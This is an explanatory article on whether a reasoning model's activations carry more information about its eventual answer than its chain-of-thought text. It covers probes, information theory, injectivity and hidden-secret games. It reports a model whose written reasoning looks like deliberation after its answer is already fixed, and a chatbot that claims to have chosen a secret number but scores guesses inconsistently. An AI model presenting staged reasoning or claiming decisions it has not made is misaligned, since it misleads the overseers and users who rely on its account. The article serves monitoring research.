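# Can a Language Model's Activations Hold More Information About Its Answer Than the Text So Far?

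## Prefixes, activations and probes

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, known as a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. The model also computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment it handles. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to predict things from these activations, such as the model's final answer. Probes can often predict that answer before the chain of thought contains any answer. Whether this means the activations hold more information about the answer than the text does depends partly on how the models work and partly on what "information" means.

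*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, a history question from MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. The model wrote that it needed to "recall the term", then went through all four options three times. Halfway through, the text still reads like someone working the question out. But a probe on the activations gave option B a probability above 90% from the first step, and its estimate did not change as the reasoning went on. B was the correct choice, according to a summary, also titled *Reasoning Theater*, from Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work.

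The puzzle is where the probe's B came from. The model computed its activations from the tokens in front of it and from its own fixed weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights could feed in the same tokens and get the same activations, so in one sense the page already contained whatever the probe found. Yet an ordinary reader would not have found it there. (A historian might have, from the question alone, which is an early hint that the reader's abilities matter.)

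### How a transformer writes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next word. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards.

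The usual design is the transformer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present it as a stack of layers, each of which adds something to a running vector at every token position. Generation is a loop:

1. The model looks up a starting vector for each token in the sequence.
2. In each layer, an attention step adds to each position's vector a weighted mixture of information from that position and all earlier ones. A feed-forward step then transforms each position's vector separately and adds the result.
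3. At the last position, the model converts the final layer's vector into one score per token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.
4. The sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities.
5. The program appends the token to the sequence and the loop starts again.

Write h(ℓ, t) for the vector at layer ℓ and position t. Leaving out some rescaling, step 2 is

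m(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + Attention(h(ℓ−1, 1), …, h(ℓ−1, t))

h(ℓ, t) = m(ℓ, t) + FeedForward(m(ℓ, t))

and step 3, in the form that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives, is

P(next token | tokens so far) = softmax(W · LN(h(L, t)))

where L is the last layer, LN is a rescaling and W is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The vectors h(ℓ, t) are the activations. The attention term stops at position t because a causal mask, which *Topological Steering* (2026) writes as an extra term inside the attention softmax, blocks everything later. New tokens therefore leave the activations at earlier positions as they were.

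In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model that receives "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If the sampler draws "all", the model runs again on the longer sequence and gives "the" 0.77. Each pass yields one token but produces much larger activations. In Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, each of these activation vectors has 2,560 entries. The model computes every entry from the tokens, so the size of the activations doesn't by itself mean that they contain more information than the text.

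Steps 1 to 3 involve no chance. Step 4 can be random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token. Boppana and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at 0.6, so the same question could have produced a different chain of thought on another run.

Identical tokens and weights give identical activations in the mathematical model, but only very nearly identical ones on ordinary hardware. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The cause is rounding. A computer stores numbers to limited precision, so (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes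 out as 0 while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1, and a server changes the order of its additions with the number of requests it is handling at once. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) calls the variation numerical rather than stochastic; the differences are in the last bits and can change which token is chosen when the top two scores nearly tie. When the engineers kept the order of addition the same, all 1,000 completions matched.

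### Notation

A comparison between text and activations needs a point in the sequence at which to make it, the cut. Let S be the prefix: all the tokens the model has processed up to the cut, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the question and the reasoning so far. Let θ be the weights, and H the activations at every layer and position up to the cut. Then

H = f_θ(S)

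where f_θ stands for steps 1 and 2 of the loop. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, state the same relation for their own probes, using the common alternative name "hidden states" for activations.

Let Y be the answer the model gives when its reasoning is complete. Unlike H, Y is generally not a function of S, because the sampler has yet to draw the tokens after the cut, and different draws can lead to different answers. Neither S nor H contains the results of those draws, so even the best probe or reader can't predict them from either.

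### What the studies predict

In the history question, the probe's target was Y, the option the model eventually chose, whether or not it was correct. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) uses the same target for probes along the complete chain of thought and finds that they are most accurate in layers between the middle and the last.

Other probes predict whether the answer will be correct. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) mentions two from 2025. Afzal and colleagues predicted whether a chain of thought would succeed, and Zhang and colleagues predicted whether an intermediate answer was right. Such a probe can do well without detecting which answer the model will give, because long, faltering work suggests a wrong answer whatever the problem is. To test how well such signs predict correctness, Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier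 on eleven features of the text, including sentence length and the frequency of backtracking sentences. It performed nearly as well as their activation probe.

Some studies predict a property of the response, such as how far along it is. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) divides each chain of thought into ten equal stretches and trains probes to predict which one a token belongs to. Chan and colleagues (2025), whom Boppana and colleagues cite, asked whether one can predict misaligned behaviour before the reasoning ends. Success at predicting one target is weak evidence of success at predicting another. For example, a probe that correctly predicts that the reasoning is 80% done may not help predict whether the answer is B.

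A probe trained to predict a model's final answer can instead pick up the candidate the model is about to name. A model that weighs several candidates writes their names, and just before each name its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for the upcoming candidate and the final answer separately in Qwen3.5-4B on a synthetic reasoning task. At the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, with the right one still unmentioned, one probe identified the upcoming candidate with 96.6% accuracy, against a chance level of 23.4%. A probe of the same design, trained on the final answer, reached 22.1%, against a chance level of 18.6%. The final answer was much easier to decode than the upcoming candidate when they tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on held-out MMLU questions, using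 a probe that read the whole prefix. Since the model, task and probe all changed together, they do not say what caused the reversal. They caution that a decodable answer does not by itself show that the model has settled on one.

### Measuring information in bits

Claude Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty with a quantity called entropy. Textbooks write it with the letter H, which here already stands for activations, so write Ent instead. If the answer takes the value y with probability P(y), then

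Ent(Y) = Σ P(y) · log₂(1/P(y))

with the sum running over all possible answers. The term log₂(1/P(y)) is large for improbable outcomes, and *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) accordingly describes entropy as average surprise. The unit is the bit. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit and three flips have 3, as *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) works out; a coin with heads on both sides has none. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time comes to about 0.47 bits.

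Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after one has learned something else. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018) explains it with a listener, Bob, who receives Alice's message over an unreliable line and must still guess in part at what she sent. In symbols, Ent(Y | S) is the entropy of Y given a particular prefix, averaged over all prefixes. Mutual information is the amount by which the uncertainty fell:

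I(Y; S) = Ent(Y) − Ent(Y | S)

Suppose a friend watches a fair coin land and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before hearing the report, you have 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin. The report is right with probability 0.9, so hearing it leaves 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the report and the coin.

The same arithmetic works for the history question. If all four options start out equally likely, Y has 2 bits of entropy. If the probe then gives B a probability of 90% and splits the rest evenly among the other options, about 0.63 bits remain. The probe has therefore removed roughly 1.4 bits of uncertainty, provided its 90% is well calibrated. Mutual information is the average of such reductions over many questions and runs.

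Measured by mutual information, the activations cannot hold more information about the answer than the text does. H is a function of S, so by the data-processing inequality I(Y; H) cannot exceed I(Y; S). But mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. The opposing case relies instead on usable information, which counts only what a reader with limited resources can extract.

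### Probes, monitors and rollouts

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector and turns it into a prediction, often by logistic regression. Good performance is usually taken to mean that the information is present in an easily accessible form, as *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that when a probe does badly, the information may be missing or may not be linearly accessible.

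An attention probe reads the activations at many positions at once, learns how much weight to give each, and combines them into a single prediction. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux answers, Boppana and colleagues' best attention probe averaged 87.98% accuracy across all points in the response, compared with 31.85% for a linear probe on one position at a time, which is not far above guessing. The signal is evidently not present at every token, which is a good reason to let H cover the whole prefix.

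A text monitor is a second language model that reads the chain of thought and makes a prediction from it. Boppana and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, told it not to solve the question itself, and let it reply "N/A" when the text didn't clearly favor an answer. These instructions made the monitor cautious, and a stronger model, or one with fewer restrictions, might have done better.

Forced answering stops the model at the cut and makes it answer immediately. For DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues inserted the end-of-reasoning marker and then the opening of the answer field, and recorded the probabilities of the four answer letters. The method needs only the prefix and a working copy of the model, so it counts as a text reader with access to the weights, even though running the model recreates the activations.

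A rollout is a continuation that the model samples from a fixed prefix to a final answer. The share of rollouts that end in B estimates the probability of B given S, without a probe. Subhnil and colleagues counted correct answers this way, using 8 rollouts for most prefixes and 16 for some. With 8 rollouts, an estimate of a true fifty-fifty chance is typically off by about 18 percentage points. For the largest models, even 8 rollouts can take too much compute.

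AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Subhnil and colleagues' activation probe predicted correct final answers with an AUROC of 0.81 on both model sizes they tested, against 0.78 and 0.77 for the classifier on text features. They also compared the larger model's failed attempts that a single step had made unrecoverable with those where another continuation could still have succeeded. Given one attempt of each kind, a probe trained on final correctness scored the unrecoverable one higher 76% of the time. Another probe, which used activations at the same layers but different labels and a different training schedule, did so 40% of the time.

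## The case that the text sets the limit

The activations H are a function of the prefix S, written H = f(S), omitting the subscript θ because the weights are fixed. By the data-processing inequality, a computation on some data cannot add information about anything else. Therefore, no probe of the activations can predict the eventual answer better than an ideal reader of the same prefix could.

### Deriving the bound

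Suppose someone learns both the prefix and the activations, one after the other. The total information about the answer doesn't depend on the order, so the chain rule for mutual information gives two expressions for it:

I(Y; S, H) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; H | S)

I(Y; S, H) = I(Y; H) + I(Y; S | H)

The term I(Y; H | S) is what the activations add for someone who already has the prefix. Given S, the activations can take only one value, so they add nothing and the term is zero. Setting the two lines equal then gives

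I(Y; H) = I(Y; S) − I(Y; S | H)

The difference I(Y; S) − I(Y; H) equals I(Y; S | H), the information the text adds about the answer once the activations are known. Mutual information is never negative, so I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; S).

The derivation holds for any Y, such as the eventual answer, its correctness or some misbehaviour a thousand tokens later. H can be the activations of a single layer, since those are also a function of S. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the same inequality to a model's internal representation of its input, and the proof allows the representation to include independent random noise. The noise must be independent because a chance event that affects both the activations and the later answer without appearing in the text can make I(Y; H | S) greater than zero. A later section covers this case. The text and the activations must also end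 at the same token, because activations from a completed chain of thought depend on tokens that a reader who stopped halfway doesn't have.

The bound holds for any score, including accuracy, squared error and AUROC, not only for information measured in bits. Suppose a probe g turns activations H into a prediction g(H). Since H = f(S), the prediction equals g(f(S)), which is a function of the prefix S. Every predictor that works from activations is therefore also a predictor that works from text, with running the model as its first step. So the best predictor from text does at least as well as the best predictor from activations.

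### A worked example

Suppose a model faces a question with two possible answers, A and B, and opens its reasoning with one of two sentences, each half the time. After one opening, 90% of rollouts end in A. After the other, 10% do. Overall the two answers are equally likely, so Y has 1 bit of entropy. A reader who knows which opening the model wrote has 0.469 bits of uncertainty left, so the text carries 0.531 bits about the answer. (This is the same sum as for the friend who misreports one coin flip in ten.)

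H can't carry 0.6 bits here, because there are only two prefixes and so the activations have at most two values. If the two prefixes produce different activations, H identifies the prefix and carries the same 0.531 bits. If the activations are identical, H is constant and carries no information.

| | Prefix | Activations that separate the openings | Activations that merge them |
|---|---|---|---|
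| Information about the answer | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
| Best possible accuracy | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Lowest possible squared error | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Activations can merge prefixes without losing information about the answer. Suppose the model can word each opening in two ways, which makes four prefixes with chances of A of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If the activations H merged the two wordings of each opening, they would lose the wording but still carry all 0.531 bits about the answer, because they only have to preserve the chance of A.

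Before the sampler chose the opening sentence, neither the text nor the activations carried any information about how this run would end. That choice supplied the 0.531 bits, and the opening was in the text before the model computed anything from it. The other 0.469 bits depend on later draws.

### The ideal reader

The ideal reader knows the model's weights and sampling settings and has unlimited computing power. Given a prefix S, this reader can run the model through every possible continuation and add up the probabilities of those that end in A. If Y is 1 for A and 0 for anything else, the total is E[Y | S], the expected value of Y given the prefix. Subhnil and colleagues call this the continuation value, with Y set to 1 for a correct answer. In the worked example, it is 0.9 or 0.1.

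Nobody can do this calculation in full, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ continuations that are ten tokens long. Sampling K rollouts gives an estimate instead, with a typical error of √(p(1−p)/K), where p is the true value. If p is 0.9, reducing the typical error to one percentage point takes about 900 rollouts.

The rollouts must also use the same settings as the run whose answer one wants to predict. In Subhnil and colleagues' data, one rollout in each set always took the most probable token, the rest were sampled at temperature 0.7, and none could exceed 4,096 tokens. The researchers point out that the average over such a set is a mixture whose weights change with the number of rollouts. This average is close to the continuation value but not quite the same, so a probe might beat a rollout estimate without beating the ideal reader.

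For squared error, one can write down exactly how much any predictor g(S) loses:

E[(Y − g(S))²] = E[Var(Y | S)] + E[(E[Y | S] − g(S))²]

The variance term comes from future sampling, and no predictor can reduce it. In the worked example it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, as in the table. The other term is the penalty for predicting something other than the continuation value. If the activations don't distinguish the two openings, the prediction has to be 0.5 each time, which adds 0.4² = 0.16 and brings the total to 0.25.

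At temperature zero there are no draws. The whole chain of thought and the answer follow from the system prompt and the question, so the continuation value is already 0 or 1 before the first token of reasoning. An ideal reader would know the answer at that point and learn nothing more about it from the reasoning. The activations over the question would also settle the answer, so long as they differed between questions with different answers. (Rounding on real hardware is a small exception.)

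Shannon information is an odd way to describe reading, because a reader learns a great deal from a chain of thought that ends with "so it must be B". Under greedy decoding, though, the text and the activations both hold the maximum information about the answer from the start, so no experiment could find a difference between them by this measure. If a probe gets better as the reasoning goes on, the improvement can't be new information in Shannon's sense.

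### Why a model cannot keep a secret

Someone who says "I've picked a number" has the number in their head, even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. If a language model could do the same, its activations would hold a choice that was missing from the text, and the bound would fail. Games in which one player keeps a secret are a natural way to test this.

In 2023, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds used the game of twenty questions to argue that a chatbot is better described as many possible characters at once than as one character who has made a decision. On that view, a model that says it is thinking of an object has not yet chosen one.

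Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, explain this limit in terms of hardware. As a model writes, the server caches intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, so that it needn't compute them again. These depend only on the tokens and the weights, and sampling randomness affects them only through the token that the sampler picks. A number that the model "chose" without writing it down would therefore leave no trace in the cache.

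Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove this in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose the visible pattern is "_ a _ e" and the player guesses K. The host must say yes if the secret word is "lake" and no if it is "cane". Both words fit the conversation so far. A host that works only from the conversation gives its replies with the same probabilities in both cases, so it can't be reliably right in both.

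The researchers then played 50 games with each of four open-weight reasoning models. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word, using five candidates that all fitted the guesses so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. The models passed in 2% to 12% of games when the researchers deleted their private reasoning after each turn, and in 82% to 98% when the reasoning was left in place. Private reasoning that stays in the model's input is part of the prefix, even if the player can't see it, so the models usually kept to one secret word only when the prefix could contain it.

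The low scores are weaker evidence than the proof, since a model could have a definite word and still answer the yes-or-no questions incorrectly. The proof also has an exception, because a host that always picks "apple" will play perfectly with no memory. But anyone who knows the weights can then predict "apple" from the request to play, so the prefix still determines the choice.

Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows against ChatGPT's voice mode. In this game, the host picks a five-digit number and scores each guess by how many digits are right and in the right place. ChatGPT, as host, said in every game that it had picked a number, but its answers became contradictory by the seventh turn. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. The next guess was 73685, and ChatGPT scored it as two digits in the right place. Because there were only five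 games and OpenAI does not publish the product's design, this illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

Consistent answers would not have shown that the host had chosen a number, either. A host with no number in mind can pick each reply at random, with probability proportional to how many of the remaining numbers fit that reply. Its games will look exactly like those of an honest host. In simulations, games with either kind of host took 5.92 guesses on average. The replies narrow down the "secret" one at a time, and each reply is in the transcript as soon as the host gives it.

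### An argument first made about BERT

The same reasoning appeared in 2020, in a dispute about grammar. BERT, an earlier transformer, turns each word of a sentence into a vector that also depends on the rest of the sentence. Researchers were training probes on these vectors to predict, for example, whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. When the probes did well, the researchers concluded that BERT encoded grammar.

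Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the result was known in advance. Let T be the grammatical label and S the sentence. Their Theorem 1 is that BERT(S) cannot provide more information about T than S does. They also assumed that BERT never gives the same vector to two different words in context, which means that one could recover the sentence from the vectors. Writing BERT⁻¹ for that recovery, the proof is one line:

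I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

Each "≥" follows from the data-processing inequality. The line begins and ends with the same quantity, so everything in between must equal it. BERT's vectors therefore carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They would carry no more than the sentence even without the assumption about distinct vectors.

They concluded that if mutual information is the measure, looking for syntax in the vectors is "nonsensical", and a perfect probe would teach us about language but nothing about BERT. They conceded that BERT might make syntax easier to extract, and urged others to define "easier" properly. The opposing case starts with that definition.

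Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show why such inequalities are hard to test. A word's BERT vector identifies the word, so it must carry at least as much information about the word's part of speech as a fixed vector that ignores the sentence. But when they trained probes on both kinds of vector in eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was higher in only five, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a trained probe estimates only a lower bound on the information present, and with limited data the two estimates can fall in the wrong order. Likewise, a probe that outperforms a text monitor doesn't contradict the limit set by the text, because the monitor may be far from ideal.

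Subhnil and colleagues apply the same argument to reasoning models, replacing the sentence with a prefix and the grammatical label with the correctness of the final answer. They write that a probe on the hidden states "is no stronger than a probe of" the prefix itself, and they make this precise in two propositions.

Proposition 1 describes what a probe would learn from correctness labels if it had unlimited data and could represent any function. It would output E[Y | H], the average continuation value of all prefixes that share the same activations. This equals the true continuation value if that value is a function of the activations the probe reads, a condition called representation sufficiency. In the worked example, activations that merge the openings fail this condition, so the probe outputs 0.5 where the true value is 0.9 or 0.1. The condition still holds if the activations merge only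 different wordings of the same opening.

They did not test whether real models meet this condition, and they warn that a vector from one token position in two layers may leave out something important. In their data, a padding error shifted the reading position backwards by up to 512 tokens. For about half of the chains of thought, the reading meant for the last step came from an earlier one. A probe that uses this earlier reading gets no information from the most recent text, so it could well fall short of an ideal reader.

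Proposition 2 is about quantities that depend on how the rest of the run turns out, such as the highest continuation value the model will reach from here to the end. If different continuations lead to different maxima, no function of the prefix or the activations can give the one that will actually occur. Changing the training labels or the loss won't help, and the best available prediction is an average over the possible continuations.

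The maximum can be known in advance even when the answer is uncertain. For example, if the chance of success stays at 0.5 until the model writes its answer, the maximum is 0.5. Subhnil and colleagues didn't measure how much the maxima vary in practice, and they don't use the proposition to explain their probes' failures.

### When the activations keep everything

The text and the activations carry equal information when I(Y; S | H) = 0, which is the sufficiency condition again when Y is the eventual answer. This holds if the map from prefixes to activations is injective, meaning that every prefix gets different activations, because one could then in principle recover the text from them. Transformers don't look injective, because attention averages many vectors into one and the rescaling step discards each vector's overall size.

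Even so, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that with probability one no two prompts up to a fixed length share the same final-layer vector at the last token. The theorem covers models of the usual design that start from random weights and train for a finite number of gradient-descent steps. The proof looks at the weights as the thing that varies:

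1. Take two different prompts and let d(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token vectors when the weights are θ.
2. The components of a transformer are all smooth in a strong sense called real-analytic, so d is too. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
3. It isn't zero everywhere. One can choose weights by hand that make an attention head look at the first token where the prompts differ, and this separates them.
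4. Random initial weights land on a set with no volume with probability zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the same holds for all of them together.
5. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of possible weights, but it cannot flatten the region onto such a thin set. Training therefore doesn't create collisions either.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) had already proved a result of this kind for models at random initialisation. The step about training makes the result relevant to models that people use. Exceptions exist only if someone builds them, for instance by giving two tokens exactly the same starting vector.

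To look for collisions in real models, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted two vectors as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs in each of two small models. They again found no collisions, though the prompts they tested are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts.

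They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text from the activation vectors at every position in one layer. Because of the causal mask, the vector at position 1 depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. It keeps that token and moves on to position 2. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, it needs at most T × V trials, and it uses gradients to try likely candidates first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. The last token's vector alone should also be enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that to future work.

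In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search for the same problem. Their method recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. Its errors were mostly on common function words, whose starting vectors are close together. They also ran the released SIPIT code on 100 prompts of the same kind, and it recovered all of them. So for short prompts and a small model, the activations do contain the text.

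### Finite precision

The injectivity proof treats every activation as a number with infinitely many digits, but in practice activations are often stored in 16 bits. A vector of 4,096 such numbers holds at most 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, and picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂(50,000) ≈ 15.6 bits. One vector therefore has enough bits to encode any sequence of up to about 4,200 tokens. At longer lengths, there are more possible sequences than possible vectors, so some sequences must share a vector.

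In practice, vectors seem to hold much less than this. By the same arithmetic, *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) puts the ceiling for a vector of 2,048 numbers at about 1,931 tokens from a larger vocabulary. In its experiments, which trained input vectors to make a model reproduce a given text, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues prove in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that past a certain length, the share of sequences a model can be made to produce from a fixed number of vectors falls exponentially. Their theoretical ceilings were roughly five to twenty times what they measured. Both studies are about input vectors, so they are only a rough guide to the vectors a model computes from text.

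Some collisions occur well before the counting limit. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) constructs pairs of long sequences ending in a repeated token, whose final vectors get closer as the sequences grow until the vectors are identical in ordinary floating-point precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions among sampled prompts in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or with 8-bit activations, but found a few with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none in 4-bit models, but their test was much milder because they rounded only the weights.

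Von Strauss also found that as prompts get longer, the hardest pairs to separate get closer relative to the number of tokens they differ in. The proof about training assumes smooth updates, which excludes common practices such as clipping large gradients and training at low precision. Injectivity is therefore a reasonable expectation for a large commercial model, with good evidence behind it, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover such a model.

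The limit of 4,200 tokens applies to a single vector. The full set H has a vector for every layer and every token, so its capacity grows with the text, at 65,536 bits per vector against 15.6 bits per token. The limit matters more for a probe that reads only the last position, particularly on chains of thought that run to tens of thousands of tokens. But ordinary text is far more predictable than arbitrary tokens, so it needs fewer bits per token, and a collision loses no information about A if both prefixes lead to the same chance of A. Collisions can only take information away from the activations, so they can only increase any advantage the text has.

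### The reader who reruns the model

The weakness of this argument is that it relies on an ideal reader, who runs the model on the prefix to work out the continuation value. Doing so produces the activations, so the "text" side of the comparison also includes the activations and everything that can be computed from them. The bound is then close to a tautology, since the activations can't hold more information about the answer than the text and the activations together. A person reading a chain of thought doesn't have the model's 671 billion weights to hand, and couldn't run the model without a computer.

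I(Y; S) doesn't account for how hard it is to extract the information, and it assumes that the reader knows the weights. Someone who doesn't know them might learn something about the model from H that the text alone would not reveal. The opposing case is built on these two points, which are serious. They show that the bound is a poor guide to whether a probe is worth having.

The bound is more useful for interpreting a successful probe. On the history question, the probe gave option B more than 90% from the first step of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Given the model's weights, the question and that first step had already fixed whatever the probe picked up. The probe therefore cannot have found a decision made in this particular run that the prefix and the weights left open.

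One can test this by taking all the prefixes where a well-calibrated probe gives some answer 90% and sampling many rollouts from each. On average, about 90% of the rollouts should end in that answer. The rollouts may disagree with the probe on a single prefix, because the probe can give the same probability to prefixes with different continuation values. But with enough rollouts and the right sampling settings, they will predict the answer at least as well as the probe overall. If a probe consistently predicted better than the rollouts, the likely explanations would be that tokens from after the cut had leaked into its input, or that the model had processed something not counted as part of S.

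## The case that activations hold more usable information

No real reader has the ideal reader's unlimited computing power, so it matters how easy information is to extract. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate this with a picture of a lion next to a hex dump of the same picture (the file's contents written as digits and letters). By Shannon's measure, the hex dump holds at least as much information as the picture, but the picture is more useful to a person who has to decide whether to run from the lion.

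A model's layers process the text in ways that a reader would otherwise have to. The resulting activations can therefore be more useful to that reader than the text, even though they contain nothing that wasn't already in the text and the weights. Quantifying this advantage requires a measure of information that depends on the reader.

### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed such a measure. Imagine a game in which a player sees X, states a probability for each possible value of Y, and then pays log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the player gave to the value that occurred. The player may only use functions from a fixed set V, called the predictive family. V might contain every logistic regression on a vector of a certain length, or every setting of the weights in a certain neural network. Write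 f[X](Y) for the probability that a function f gives to the true Y after seeing X. Then

Ent_V(Y | X) = lowest average of log₂(1/f[X](Y)) over all f in V

and Ent_V(Y) is the lowest average cost when the player doesn't see X. (Xu and colleagues write H_V, but H already stands for activations here.) The V-information from X to Y is the saving:

I_V(X → Y) = Ent_V(Y) − Ent_V(Y | X)

Any forecast the player could make after seeing X must also be available in the family V as a constant forecast, so that the player can ignore X. This condition keeps V-information from being negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. For a multiple-choice answer, most families include every constant forecast, so Ent_V(Y) is the ordinary entropy of Y. Adding functions to the family can then raise usable information but never lower it, and usable information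 never exceeds the mutual information.

On the history question, a text reader who knew no history would gain nothing, while the probe on DeepSeek-R1's activations gained about 1.4 bits.

Xu and colleagues use an encrypted message to explain why computation can raise V-information. Let X be a message encrypted with RSA, whose encryption key is public, and let Y be a label to predict from the message. With unlimited computing power, one could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with Y. Let V be a class of ordinary language-processing programs and t the decryption step. These programs can predict Y to some extent from the plain text but hardly at all from the encrypted version, so I_V(t(X) → Y) is greater than I_V(X → Y), which is close to zero.

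Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, say the inequality is not violated, because a computed feature adds no information and only makes existing information more usable. The second description is better because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and V-information is a different quantity.

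The inequality holds again if the text reader's family includes running the model and then applying any of the probes. I_V(S → Y) is then at least as large as I_V(H → Y). So the activations can hold more usable information only if the text reader can't run the model or isn't allowed to. Any claim that they do hold more therefore depends on which two readers are compared. The readers can't have exactly the same family, because one takes words and the other takes vectors, and a researcher can inflate the activations' advantage by choosing a weak text reader.

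V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune a model once with the input and once without it, then compare the log-probabilities the two versions give the right answers on new examples. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a T5 language model got 0.969 bits of V-information from the full sentences and 0.289 bits from just the words the two sentences shared. Xu and colleagues prove that for a simple enough family of models, the estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N for N examples.

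### The exclusive-or example

Let a and b be independent fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Together, a and b determine Y, so they carry 1 bit of Shannon information about it.

A linear reader forecasts Y by logistic regression on a and b. Y is 1 half the time whether a is 0 or 1, and the same is true for b, so neither flip changes the odds by itself. Y depends on the combination of the two, and a weighted sum can't make the effect of a depend on b. The average log loss is a convex function of the reader's weights, and its slope is zero when both weights are zero, so no other weights do better. The best linear forecast is therefore 50% every time. Its log loss is 1 bit, the same as guessing without a and b, so their V-information about Y is zero.

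We can now add a hidden unit equal to a times b. A single ReLU neuron, a common type that outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, can compute this as max(0, a + b − 1).

| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the extra unit, Y = a + b − 2ab is a weighted sum. The linear reader can scale up the weights to make its forecasts arbitrarily close to certain, so it gains the full bit. An ideal reader gains nothing, because the new unit is a function of a and b.

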